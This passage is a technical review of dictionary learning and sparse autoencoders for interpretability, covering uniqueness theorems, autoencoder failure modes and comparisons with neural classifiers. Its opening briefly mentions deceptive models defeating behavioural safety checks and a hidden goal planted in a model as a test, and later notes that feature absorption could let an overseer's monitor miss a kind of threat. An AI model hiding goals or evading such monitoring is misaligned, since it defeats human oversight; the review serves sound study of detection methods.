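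In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had given up complete reverse-engineering in favour of work that it could test on concrete tasks. Its reasons included the persistent reconstruction error of learned dictionaries. They also included self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment understates what the disabled part does. The team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal planted in a model as a test. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that judging interpretability by such tasks favours work that improves scores over work that produces understanding. This is a drawback if the eventual aim is to find failures for which no task exists yet, but without such tasks it is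 hard to tell whether an explanation is correct or merely plausible.

The dispute remains open. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust against deceptive models, which supports Amodei's first premise. They also find it unclear whether current ways of studying a network's internals are adequate for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

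## Theorems on when a learned dictionary is the right one

Interpreting a dictionary's atoms is informative only if the data determined them, rather than chance in training. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct a network's activations equally well with equally sparse codes, but one has a single atom for flattery and the other spreads the same activity over a dozen atoms with different labels. Labeling the atoms of either dictionary would then explain little about the network.

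A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, up to the order and scale of its atoms. Data cannot determine order or scale, because reordering the atoms along with their weights, or doubling an atom and halving its weights, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Neither change affects what the atoms mean.

### When a sparse code is unique

Take the dictionary as known for now, with all atoms of length 1. Let μ be the largest overlap between two different atoms, that is, the largest absolute value of their inner product. If a code rebuilds x exactly with fewer than

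½(1 + 1/μ)

nonzero weights, then every other exact code for x has more. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved this in 2003.

To prove this, suppose two different codes rebuild the same x. Their difference v then satisfies Dv = 0. Let vᵢ be the entry of v with the largest absolute value, and let s be the number of nonzero entries. The other s − 1 atoms have to cancel vᵢdᵢ, but each has an overlap of at most μ with dᵢ and a weight no larger than |vᵢ|. Together they can cancel at most (s − 1)μ|vᵢ|, so s must be at least 1 + 1/μ. The two codes therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero weights between them, so if one has fewer than half that number, the other has more than half.

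In the three-atom example, d₂ and d₃ overlap most, with μ = 0.8, and the bound is ½(1 + 1.25) = 1.125, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom, such as (0, 0, 2) for the input (1.2, 1.6). No better guarantee is possible here, because the input (1, 1) has three two-atom codes, (1, 1, 0), (0.25, 0, 1.25) and (0, −⅓, 1⅔). An L1 penalty would favour (0.25, 0, 1.25), whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

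The sparsity bound is also restrictive for large dictionaries. For p atoms in m dimensions, μ is at least √((p − m)/(m(p − 1))) (the Welch bound). In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,896 atoms on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small. Its μ is therefore at least about 0.035, so the sparsity bound covers codes with at most 14 atoms, but the autoencoder used about 36 on average.

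Its codes can still be right, because the bound is only a sufficient condition. Shi and colleagues point to a stronger property, restricted isometry, which requires the atoms in every small group to be nearly perpendicular to each other. When a dictionary has this property, sparse optimisation can recover codes with many more active atoms. Suitable random directions have it with high probability, but learned atoms are not random. Checking the property exactly for a large dictionary is intractable in general.

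μ also does not account for how often two atoms are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a measure that multiplies the inner product of two atoms by how often both are active and by the average product of their weights when they are. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.8 that are never active together score zero. On activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, autoencoders with tightly constrained encoders reduced overlap selectively among atoms that were active together, so the worst-case μ probably overstates the problem in practice. But the measure takes the learned codes as given, so a low score is not evidence that the atoms are the right ones.

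### When the data determine the dictionary

Dictionary learning has to find the atoms as well as the codes. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied a simple version with no noise and linearly independent atoms, as many as there are dimensions. They assumed that each weight is nonzero with the same small probability, independently of the others. They proved that on the order of m log m examples, where m is the number of atoms, determine the dictionary with high probability. If each example uses only about one atom, fewer examples would not be enough, because some atoms would never appear.

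The proof relies on the sparsity of the rows of Z in X = DZ, where each row lists one atom's weights across all the examples. The rows of any other solution are linear combinations of these rows. If each atom occurs in 5 per cent of the examples, a combination of two rows is nonzero in nearly 10 per cent of them. Combining rows makes them less sparse, so the true rows are the sparsest ones available.

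Even a unique dictionary can be hard to find. The algorithm of Spielman and colleagues searches for these sparse rows by solving a series of linear programs. It provably succeeds if each example uses at most about √m atoms and there are on the order of m² log² m examples. Beyond about √(m log m) atoms per example, algorithms of this kind fail with high probability, even where the dictionary is still unique. For m = 768, ignoring the unknown constants, the formulas give 28 atoms per example, with 5,000 examples for uniqueness and 26 million for the algorithm. Both amounts of data are modest next to the 406 million tokens of text that O'Neill and colleagues used.

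Superposition requires more atoms than dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011) treat this overcomplete case in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that no two codes with at most k atoms produce the same data vector, so the codes would be unique if the dictionary were known. They prove that, given enough examples, any dictionary that reconstructs all the data exactly with at most k atoms per example is the true one, whichever algorithm found it, apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

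When k = 2, for instance, examples that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and examples that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along atom 1. With enough examples in every such plane, the data determine all the planes and therefore all the atoms.

The proof needs examples for every possible set of k atoms, and k + 1 random examples per set are enough. For the face dictionary, with 441 atoms and ten atoms per patch, this comes to about 8 × 10²⁰ patches, whereas Aharon and colleagues had 11,000. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that their sample sizes could be improved, and the square case suggests that the true requirement may be far smaller. Real data are also never exact sparse sums, and they lack many of the combinations because some things never occur together.

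Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which researchers multiplied patches of natural images by a random matrix that halved their dimension, then learned a dictionary for the compressed patches. The atoms looked like noise, but the codes matched those for the full patches, and correlating each weight with the original images recovered the familiar edge-like patterns. Atoms learned from a network's activations can't be interpreted by eye either, and people interpret them by looking at the inputs that activate them.

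### Low-rank models

Low-rank models have a more basic problem. Call the two thin matrices U and V, so that X ≈ UV. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V).

The parts in UR fit the data exactly as well as the parts in U, no matter how much data there is. For example, the vector (3, 1) is 3 times (1, 0) plus (0, 1), but it is also 2 times (1, 1) plus (1, −1). The data determine the space the parts span, but not the parts themselves. PCA picks one solution by requiring perpendicular directions ordered by variance, but the process that produced the data may not have followed that convention. In a sparse dictionary model, mixing the parts usually makes the codes less sparse, so sparsity can single out one solution.

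Non-negative matrix factorisation rules out many choices of R, including the one that produced the part (1, −1), but sometimes more than one set of parts still fits the data. For example, the data vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) could be non-negative sums of the parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or they could be the parts themselves. In 2003, Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave conditions under which this ambiguity disappears. Each part must have some coordinate, such as a pixel, that no other part uses (a condition they called separability), and the data must contain the parts in all their combinations. Including (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the data would remove the ambiguity in the example, because non-negative vectors can add up to (1, 0) only if they are all multiples of it, and the same is true of (0, 1). In patches of natural images, no pixel is used by only one part, which may be why Mairal and colleagues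 saw no interpretable parts there.

For robust PCA, the theorem by Candès and colleagues requires the low-rank part to be spread out, a condition called incoherence. Let the low-rank part L be an n × n matrix of rank r, and let the columns of P and Q be its left and right singular vectors. Every row of P and Q must have squared length at most νr/n, and every entry of PQᵀ must have absolute value at most √(νr)/n. The average squared row length is r/n, so ν = 1 means that all rows have equal length, and larger values of ν allow more concentration. The theorem permits a rank of up to a small constant times n/(ν log² n). This excludes a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in one corner. Its PQᵀ has an entry of 1, so ν must be at least n², which makes the permitted rank less than 1.

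Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only L as a whole, so the rotation ambiguity remains for anyone who wants to name its parts.

### What sparse autoencoders can get wrong

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed sparse autoencoders and several related tools. They make the most favourable assumption, that activations are exact sums of fixed feature directions with non-negative weights. They also leave out the bias terms and assume that features are so rare that two are seldom active at once. Under these conditions, the reconstruction error is zero, to a close approximation, exactly when the autoencoder returns each feature direction unchanged. When there are more atoms than features, many autoencoders do this, including some that contain no true feature.

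For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the four atoms are (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and their negatives. If the encoder uses the same four vectors as weights, the ReLU keeps only the atoms that point towards the input, and every reconstruction is perfect. But no atom lies along a feature, and each feature activates two atoms.

An L1 penalty would discourage this particular mistake, because the weights for a feature of strength 1 add up to 1.41 here but only 1 with the true atoms. The loss that Tang and colleagues analyse has no such penalty, and its sparsity comes only from the activation function. Their theorem is therefore strong evidence that a low reconstruction error does not show the atoms are correct, but weaker evidence against training with a well-chosen penalty. Shi and colleagues describe a separate analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which the optimal autoencoder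 recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

Training can also stall. Suppose one atom is (½, ½) and responds to both features, while a second atom never activates. The dictionary then reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½. Small changes to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone do not reduce this error. Tang and colleagues proved that such a point exists for every way of grouping the features that an encoder can produce, provided at least one atom responds to several features. How often training ends at such a point is an empirical question. In their run on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 atoms, resetting the unused atoms after 5,000 steps lowered the final error, which suggests that ordinary training had stalled.

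Concepts with subtypes cause a problem that is harder to notice, called feature absorption. If an encoder can have one atom for all dogs, then for at least one breed, such as Border collies, it can instead have a separate atom and a "dog" atom that does not activate on that breed. Someone who checks the "dog" atom's strongest examples will see only dogs and find the label accurate. An overseer who relies on an atom for threats could likewise miss one kind of threat entirely.

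Tang and colleagues add information that the unlabelled activations lack by fixing some atoms in advance along directions computed from labelled examples, such as the average activation for each class of image. Another way to get more information is to choose the inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Liu, who recovers more directions than there are dimensions from a sum of one-dimensional functions, provided the algorithm can choose inputs and observe noisy outputs. Sparse autoencoders are usually limited to the activations that the training text produces.

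### One-pass and optimised codes

Even with the right dictionary, an autoencoder can compute the wrong codes. The amortisation gap is the difference between its codes and the best sparse codes. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal code for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues proved that the standard encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, is not flexible enough when the number of atoms, p, exceeds the number of dimensions, m, and inputs can combine any two or more atoms, up to some limit. This holds even if optimisation could recover all of these codes. The encoder computes the p inputs to the nonlinearity from only m measurements, so they cannot vary independently enough to produce every sparse code.

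The three-atom dictionary shows the obstacle in an even simpler case, where each input is a positive multiple of one atom. The overlap bound guarantees that these codes are unique. To compute them, the encoder's third unit must output t for the input td₃ and 0 for td₁ and td₂, for every t > 0, so its bias must be zero. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the unit's score for d₃ is 0.6 times its score for d₁ plus 0.8 times its score for d₂. If the unit outputs 0 for d₁ and d₂, those two scores are zero or negative, so it must also output 0 for d₃. Matching pursuit gets all three cases right because it compares the atoms before choosing one.

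It is less clear how much this matters for real activations, which may contain only some of the possible combinations. Costa and Tolooshams note that the gap can be small for data similar to the encoder's training data. In the GPT-2 comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, however, an encoder with one extra hidden layer lowered the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 while using 31 atoms per input instead of 36. Its atoms were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each atom, and a second copy used it to predict which new examples would activate that atom. The median F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.83, against about 0.6 for the standard encoder.

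An iterative sparse coding method also scored about 0.6 and had a higher error, 0.070, though it used only around 19 atoms per input. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly. They could not explain why the extra layer helped so much. Keeping a trained dictionary and replacing only its encoder with a search for each input also improves the codes, but leaves any faults in the atoms.

A layer must also be wide enough for its features to be read back. Suppose that up to k of p features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map needs a width of k², up to logarithmic factors, to read back every combination within a fixed error. Sparse optimisation needs only about k log(p/k). Doubling k roughly quadruples the required width for the linear map and doubles it for optimisation. If k stays fixed, the number of features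 can grow exponentially with the width in either case. For a linear map followed by a ReLU, as in a standard autoencoder, the required width depends on which inputs occur.

This strengthens the worry that a powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot use. When a layer is wide enough to recover features by optimisation but too narrow to read them linearly, a search can recover values that no single linear map recovers for every combination of features. Later layers begin with linear maps, so they may have the same difficulty. However, the linear bound concerns the worst combination of features, and average accuracy on real text could be much better.

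### Are activations sparse sums of directions?

Every recovery guarantee above assumes that the data were built from the kind of parts the method is designed to find. None of the theorems shows that a language model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse coding could recover the hidden variables that generate a network's data, such as whether a scene contains an elephant. This requires the data to have true hidden variables, an assumption Klindt and colleagues call "somewhat controversial". Earlier proofs show that, under further conditions, a network trained to classify the data represents these variables up to a linear transformation, and sparse coding can then separate them. To illustrate, Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to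 its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activations for a picture of both. This is good evidence that activations add for a few simple combinations, but it doesn't show that all activations decompose this way.

They treat human understanding of the variables as a further, optional assumption. Because the true variables are unknown, they propose measuring the interpretability of the recovered ones separately. A dictionary could therefore be unique and correct and still contain atoms that match no human concept. For example, the sparsest description of a set of animal photographs might use an atom for "pale fur against a dark background" and none for "cat".

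Concepts with a continuous range of values raise a different objection. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, and the days formed a loop, which no single direction can represent. When the researchers moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model appears to use this geometry.

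A dictionary can still reconstruct the loop. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space containing the curve, and tiling when each atom covers its own stretch, such as one day. They proved that an ideal sparse search achieves capture if exactly k atoms span the curve's k-dimensional space, the reconstruction error is low and μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is the overlap bound rearranged. For a loop in a plane, k is 2, so the condition is μ < ⅓. But capture brings back the rotation ambiguity, because any two perpendicular atoms in the plane work equally well and neither represents a day. Tiling produces atoms with clear labels, but the labels alone don't show that the days form a cycle, and nothing determines how many tiles there should be.

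In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders mix the two, with many redundant atoms that each respond to an irregular range of values. They suggest this helps explain why separate training runs yield different atoms and why steering with a single atom often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve. They propose searching for groups of atoms that tend to occur together or to exclude one another, and interpreting each group as a whole. This approach keeps the learned dictionary but no longer assumes that each atom represents one concept.

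No one knows how much of a language model's activity has this curved form. Shi and colleagues conclude that the examples found so far limit the one-direction-per-feature picture but do not establish how common the exceptions are. Bhalla and colleagues use sums of curved sets as a working model without claiming that networks follow it.

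## Accuracy of dictionary classifiers compared with neural networks

A dictionary model can replace a neural network only if it performs about as well. Rudin's evidence that interpretable models need not lose accuracy comes mostly from tabular data, whereas researchers have tested dictionary classifiers mainly on images. The face recognition and early ImageNet systems would not be competitive today, but their results still help show what a dictionary contributes to accuracy and what it lacks.

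### Faces rebuilt from other faces

Mairal and colleagues call face recognition an important success of sparse methods in classification. They mean a method that Wright, Yang and colleagues published in 2009 in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*. It learns no dictionary, because the atoms are the training photographs themselves, several for each person. It identifies a new photograph x in three steps:

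1. Find a sparse code z that rebuilds x from the photographs of everyone in the database.
2. For one person, keep the weights on that person's photographs, set the others to zero, and measure the distance between the resulting sum and x.
3. Repeat step 2 for every person and choose the one with the smallest distance.

A second version adds an unknown error e to account for sunglasses or damaged pixels, and minimises ‖z‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to Dz + e = x. This assumes that the errors are also sparse, affecting only some of the pixels.

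Faces suit this model unusually well. In theory, photographs of a matte, convex object in a fixed pose lie near a low-dimensional space, whatever the lighting. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues checked this in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (2011), using Extended Yale B, a database of 38 people under varying light. After robust PCA removed shadows and highlights, only the first nine singular values were significant. This gives a physical reason to expect a photograph to be a weighted sum of others of the same person, though it no longer applies if the person turns their head or the photographs are badly aligned. No comparable reason is yet known for the activations of a language model.

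Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Representation based Classification for Face Recognition*, developed an objection that some of them had first raised in 2011, which is that sparsity was not what made the method work. A database usually has too few photographs of each person to rebuild a new one. But faces resemble each other, so other people's photographs can supply what is missing. Zhang and colleagues thought that this borrowing mattered much more than the L1 penalty. To test the idea, they used a squared penalty, for which the code has a direct formula,

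z = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀx,

where I is the identity matrix. A computer can work out everything in front of x once and reuse it for each new photograph.

The 2011 experiments compared both penalties with a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time. The AR tests used photographs of 100 people from the AR database. The first three rows are for tests that represented each face as a short list of numbers from PCA.

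| Test | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended Yale B, 300 numbers per face | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| AR, 300 numbers per face | 93.3% | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| AR, 54 numbers per face | 83.3% | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| AR, sunglasses | 87.0% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
| AR, scarves | 59.5% | 90.5% | 16.5% |

With 300 numbers per face, the L1 penalty brought no benefit. On a third database, with 249 people, the squared penalty took 0.013 seconds per photograph, while the most accurate L1 solver took 21 seconds and a faster one took 1.8 seconds. A separate test involved telling men from women, with 350 training photographs of each. These were enough to code a face against each group separately, without borrowing photographs from the other group. This method was 94.9 per cent accurate with either penalty, compared with 92.3 per cent for the original sparse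 method.

The L1 penalty did help when each face had only 54 numbers. Zhang and colleagues explain that with so little information, photographs of the wrong people can receive large weights, which the L1 penalty suppresses. The three-atom dictionary gives an extreme example. Let d₁ and d₂ be photographs of Anna, d₃ a photograph of Ben, and (1.2, 1.6) the new photograph. The sparse code (0, 0, 1.9) leaves an error of 0.1 for Ben and 2 for Anna, so the method chooses Ben. A squared penalty of any strength gives weights proportional to (1.2, 1.6, 2). Anna's two weighted photographs then add up to the same vector as Ben's weighted photograph, so the method can't choose between Anna and Ben.

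The later paper *Sparseness helps* (2015) disputes that sparsity can be dropped without losing accuracy. Its method, which combines the squared-penalty code with a sparse code from orthogonal matching pursuit, was more accurate than the best methods that used only the squared penalty.

In a 2011 paper, Wright and colleagues answered a different critique, which proposed using plain least squares. They replaced random pixels in the Yale photographs with noise. With half of the pixels corrupted, the sparse method still recognised every face, while least squares recognised 83 per cent. With 70 per cent corrupted, the sparse method recognised 91 per cent and least squares 39 per cent. Solid obstructions were harder, and the sparse method broke down when a block covered much more than 30 per cent of the face. A scarf covers over 40 per cent, which explains the poor result in the table. However,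 this robustness comes from the sparse error e and doesn't show that the weights on the photographs need to be sparse, so Zhang and colleagues' main point still holds.

On undisguised AR faces, each represented by 300 numbers, the sparse and squared penalties gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. The sparse code took longer to compute, but its decisions are easier to interpret because it uses only a few photographs, which a person could look at. The squared penalty puts some weight on nearly all 700.

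None of these tests compared the dictionary classifiers with a deep network. Facebook's DeepFace, a deep network from 2014, reached about 97 per cent accuracy at judging whether two photographs from the web showed the same person. People in such photographs turn their heads and the lighting is uncontrolled, so the sum-of-photographs model does not hold.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest of 2010 asked for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and supplied 1.2 million labelled examples. The best entry used dictionaries. Lin, Lv and colleagues, in *Large-scale Image Classification*, describe how it worked:

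1. Cover the image with patches of three sizes, from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels. Describe each patch by fixed formulas that record the directions of its edges and its texture.
2. Code each description using a dictionary learned by k-means clustering.
3. Pool the codes within several regions of the image and join the results into one long vector.
4. Give this vector to 1,000 linear classifiers, one per category.

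Lin and colleagues used six combinations of descriptions and coding methods, then combined the scores. Three of the six used local coordinate coding, which finds the atoms nearest to a patch, typically 20, and fits the patch using only those. This makes the code sparse without an L1 penalty. Lin and colleagues found that it often classified images at least as well as traditional sparse coding, with much less computation. The other three used super-vector coding, which finds the single nearest atom and records how the patch differs from it.

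*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network now known as AlexNet. On the 2010 test images, it compares the network with that year's contest winner, listed as "sparse coding", and with a later system based on Fisher vectors, which also summarise hand-designed patch descriptions. The top-1 error is the share of images for which the program's first guess is wrong, and the top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses is right.

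| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse coding, 2010 | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Fisher vectors | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 17.0% |

AlexNet made about 40 per cent fewer top-5 errors than the dictionary system. The systems differed mainly in how much they learned from the labels. In the dictionary system, people chose the formulas that described the patches, k-means found the atoms without the labels, and only the linear classifiers at the end used them. If the formulas discarded a detail needed to tell two breeds of dog apart, no later step could recover it.

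AlexNet took pixels as input, and backpropagation adjusted all its layers to reduce classification errors. It had five convolutional layers in sequence, each applying the same small filters across its input, so a later layer could respond to combinations of patterns from an earlier one. Each model in the 2010 system had a single layer of atoms. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points.

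Some of the gap is probably due to training techniques rather than learned features. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

### Attempts to close the gap

Training the atoms for classification should help if dictionaries did poorly because they ignored the labels. Mairal, Bach and Ponce tried this in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (2012), using dictionaries of 300 atoms on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The test error was 2.36 per cent with atoms learned only to reconstruct the digits, and 0.54 per cent with atoms learned together with the classifier. The lower figure was close to the error rates of neural networks at the time, although the best of them, a committee of convolutional networks published the same year, reached 0.23 per cent.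 MNIST is much easier than ImageNet because its digits are small, centred and free of background.

*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2020) describes a dictionary classifier that was more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet. The system first applies a scattering transform, a fixed sequence of wavelet filters and absolute values whose output changes little when the image is slightly shifted or distorted. It then computes a sparse code with one learned dictionary and passes the code to a classifier. The dictionary and classifier are trained together on labeled images.

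This shows that a single dictionary, trained on labels and given good fixed features, can match the accuracy that AlexNet reached with several learned convolutional layers. But AlexNet was then eight years old, and the best networks had more than halved its error. The system is also harder to interpret than the term "single dictionary" suggests, because its atoms are defined over scattering features and cannot be displayed as image patches, and because computing the code takes many sequential thresholding steps.

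*Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Models for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced convolutional layers in ordinary deep networks with layers that solve a sparse coding problem. Each such layer has its own dictionary of small patterns, which can appear anywhere in the layer's input, and outputs the sparse code. These networks performed about as well as conventional ones on ImageNet and on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. They were also more robust to noise in the images, because the sparsity penalty can be raised at test time to keep more of the noise out of the code.

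By then, dictionary methods had largely matched the accuracy of the particular networks they were compared with, but they had done so by becoming deep networks themselves. Their predictions depend on all the layers, and only the first layer's atoms can describe the image itself. Unlike an ordinary convolutional layer, each layer still has a stated purpose, which is to reconstruct its input from a few atoms. White-box transformers extend this idea by deriving every layer from an objective based on compression and sparsity.

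### Equal accuracy and unequal readability

An accuracy table shows that a code keeps the information needed for a task, but not whether a person can use the code to understand a decision or whether retraining the model would produce the same atoms.

The 2010 ImageNet winner was already hard to read, so the field lost very little readability when AlexNet beat it. Such a table therefore doesn't necessarily compare a readable model with an opaque one. The 2010 system, by Lin and colleagues, described each image with six long vectors containing 1,179,648 numbers, and each category had a weight for every number. That makes about 1.2 billion classifier weights, roughly twenty times AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Its dictionary atoms were cluster centres in a space of edge and texture statistics.

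Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, tried to compare interpretability directly. They accept Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes and want models made of readable components. They used 1,000 charts, such as line and bar graphs, which are a sensible choice because somebody put each line there for a reason. Their long-term aim is to describe charts to people who can't see them.

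Kim and colleagues trained a sparse coding model and a convolutional autoencoder of equivalent design. Both used 128 patterns of 16 × 16 pixels, applied across the image in steps of four pixels. The autoencoder computes each pattern's response independently. In the sparse model, active patterns suppress similar ones in proportion to their overlap, so a pattern that accounts for a patch by itself keeps similar patterns inactive. The autoencoder learned nothing recognisable until the team added noise to its inputs, and too much noise made its training unstable. They used the best stable version for the comparison.

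For one patch of one chart, the sparse model used 5 of its 128 atoms, while all 128 of the autoencoder's filters responded. Kim and colleagues also compared two patterns from each model, a red diagonal line and a blue one. The autoencoder's two filters responded almost identically across the chart, and to fine detail in general, whereas the sparse model's two atoms responded only where the chart resembled them. Across the whole collection, the average cross-correlation between responses, which measures how much different patterns respond together, was 29.54 for the sparse model and 420.80 for the autoencoder.

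This is a small test, and much of the result follows from the set-up. The sparse model's objective rewards zeros, so finding many zeros mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. Mutual suppression likewise lowers the correlation by design. A fairer comparison would be with an autoencoder also trained to produce sparse codes. Only the researchers judged whether the atoms were meaningful, by matching some of them to parts of charts by eye. Nobody tested whether a reader could predict what an atom would respond to, or whether the sparse model was as accurate at any task as the model it was compared with. The selective responses are encouraging, but although atoms must respond selectively to be readable, selectivity is only weak evidence that people can read them.

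### Where dictionaries are still useful

Dictionaries compare relatively well with neural networks on small data sets. A hyperspectral camera records many wavelengths at each pixel, and a person must label pixels as, say, maize or asphalt to train a classifier. In *Discriminative Robust Deep Dictionary Learning for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) argue that convolutional networks tend to overfit when there are few labelled examples. They stacked several dictionaries and trained them one at a time, each on the codes from the one before, with the last trained jointly with a linear classifier. The method penalises absolute instead of squared errors, so a few dead pixels affect the result less. On standard hyperspectral images, the method outperformed a convolutional network and two older kinds of deep network.

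The model was again somewhat harder to interpret. Only the final code is sparse, and a nonlinear function separates each dictionary from the next, so an atom at the last level doesn't correspond to a spectrum that a geologist or farmer would recognise. The result is stronger evidence that dictionaries can be accurate when data is scarce than that they are interpretable.

Dictionaries are better established in sciences where researchers want the parts themselves. For example, neuroscientists film brain tissue in which active cells light up, and need to separate cells whose images overlap. The CaImAn software (Giovannucci et al., 2019) does this with a constrained form of non-negative matrix factorisation, in which each part consists of one cell's outline and its brightness over time. A researcher can check whether the outline looks like a cell, and CaImAn uses a small convolutional network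 to help with this check.

Cancer researchers use non-negative factorisation in a similar way. *The Repertoire of Mutational Signatures in Human Cancer* (Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied it to mutations from thousands of tumours. Each part is a typical mixture of mutation types, and some parts match the damage that tobacco smoke or ultraviolet light is known to cause. A neural network that predicted the type of tumour more accurately would not replace this analysis, because the researchers want to know what caused the mutations. These are probably the best examples of readable dictionaries in practice. Researchers in these cases also have independent knowledge of what the parts should look like, which they lack for a language model's activations.

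No stand-alone dictionary model performs general language tasks, such as answering questions, writing programs or holding a conversation. Factorising a table of word counts can sort documents by topic, but the counts discard word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same code. A language model has to combine each word with what came before it, and a single dictionary has no mechanism for this. Even the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues, which starts from dictionary learning, uses a white-box transformer for text, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones.

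## White-box transformers and other networks derived from sparse coding

A designer can also start from a sparse coding objective and derive a neural network from it, so that each layer has a known purpose before training begins. The usual technique is unrolling, which turns the successive steps of an optimisation algorithm into the layers of a network. The simplest case is ISTA, whose step for computing a sparse code can take the form

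z ← S(Az + Bx; λ/L), with A = I − DᵀD/L and B = Dᵀ/L.

Each ISTA step multiplies the current code by one matrix and the input by another, adds the results and applies a threshold. A neural network layer similarly multiplies by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. If the code must be nonnegative, the threshold is exactly a ReLU with a bias of −λ/L. Ten ISTA steps therefore form a ten-layer network in which every layer uses the same weights and also receives the original input.

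For the three-atom dictionary with L = 2, the first row of A is (0.5, 0, −0.3) and the second is (0, 0.5, −0.4). The negative entries come from the overlaps with d₃, so an active third atom lowers the weights on the other two. It does so gradually, which is why ISTA needed nearly a hundred steps.

Gregor and LeCun shortened the process in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010). They fixed a small number of steps and learned A, B and the thresholds from examples to bring the output close to the best sparse code. Their network, LISTA (for "learned ISTA"), needs fewer steps because its matrices suit the inputs that occur in practice. But A and B no longer have to correspond to any dictionary. With only one step from an all-zero code, the term containing A is zero, and the network has the same form as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder.

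### Tracing atoms to training images

Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, kept the dictionary by using the same D in every unrolled step and in the final reconstruction, so D contains all the learned weights. This let them prove how close training gets to the true dictionary. The L1 penalty makes codes too small (1.9 instead of 2 in the worked example), and this error carries over to the atoms. If λ decreases from layer to layer on a suitable schedule, the error disappears and training converges to the true dictionary. With a fixed λ, training is only guaranteed to get close. Both results assume that the data are sparse sums of atoms and that the starting dictionary is near the true one.

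They also showed where the atoms come from. Suppose the training objective includes a small penalty (ω/2)‖D‖² on the size of the dictionary. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + ωI)⁻¹,

where X contains the training examples and Z their codes. Every atom is therefore a weighted sum of training examples. With a single atom, ω = 1, and two images that use the atom with weights 1 and 2, the atom is (x₁ + 2x₂)/6.

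Tolooshams and Ba trained such a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and showed the training images that contributed most and least to an atom. The reconstruction of a new image is also a weighted sum of training images, and those with codes most similar to the new image's code contribute most. For one test image of a 1, the similarities to the training images of 1s formed two groups, one for digits leaning left and one for digits leaning right. When the network received photographs of objects instead of digits, even the largest contributions were between a tenth and half of their usual size, a sign that the reconstruction was poor.

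The formula holds for any dictionary learned with this objective, whether or not the network is unrolled. It helps explain why an atom exists, especially if a few training images account for most of the sum. But the sum generally includes all of the roughly 30,000 training images, and knowing how much each image contributed to an atom is different from knowing what the atom means. The formula also applies only to atoms trained for reconstruction, not to those trained to reduce classification errors, which are usually more accurate.

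### The objective of the white-box transformer

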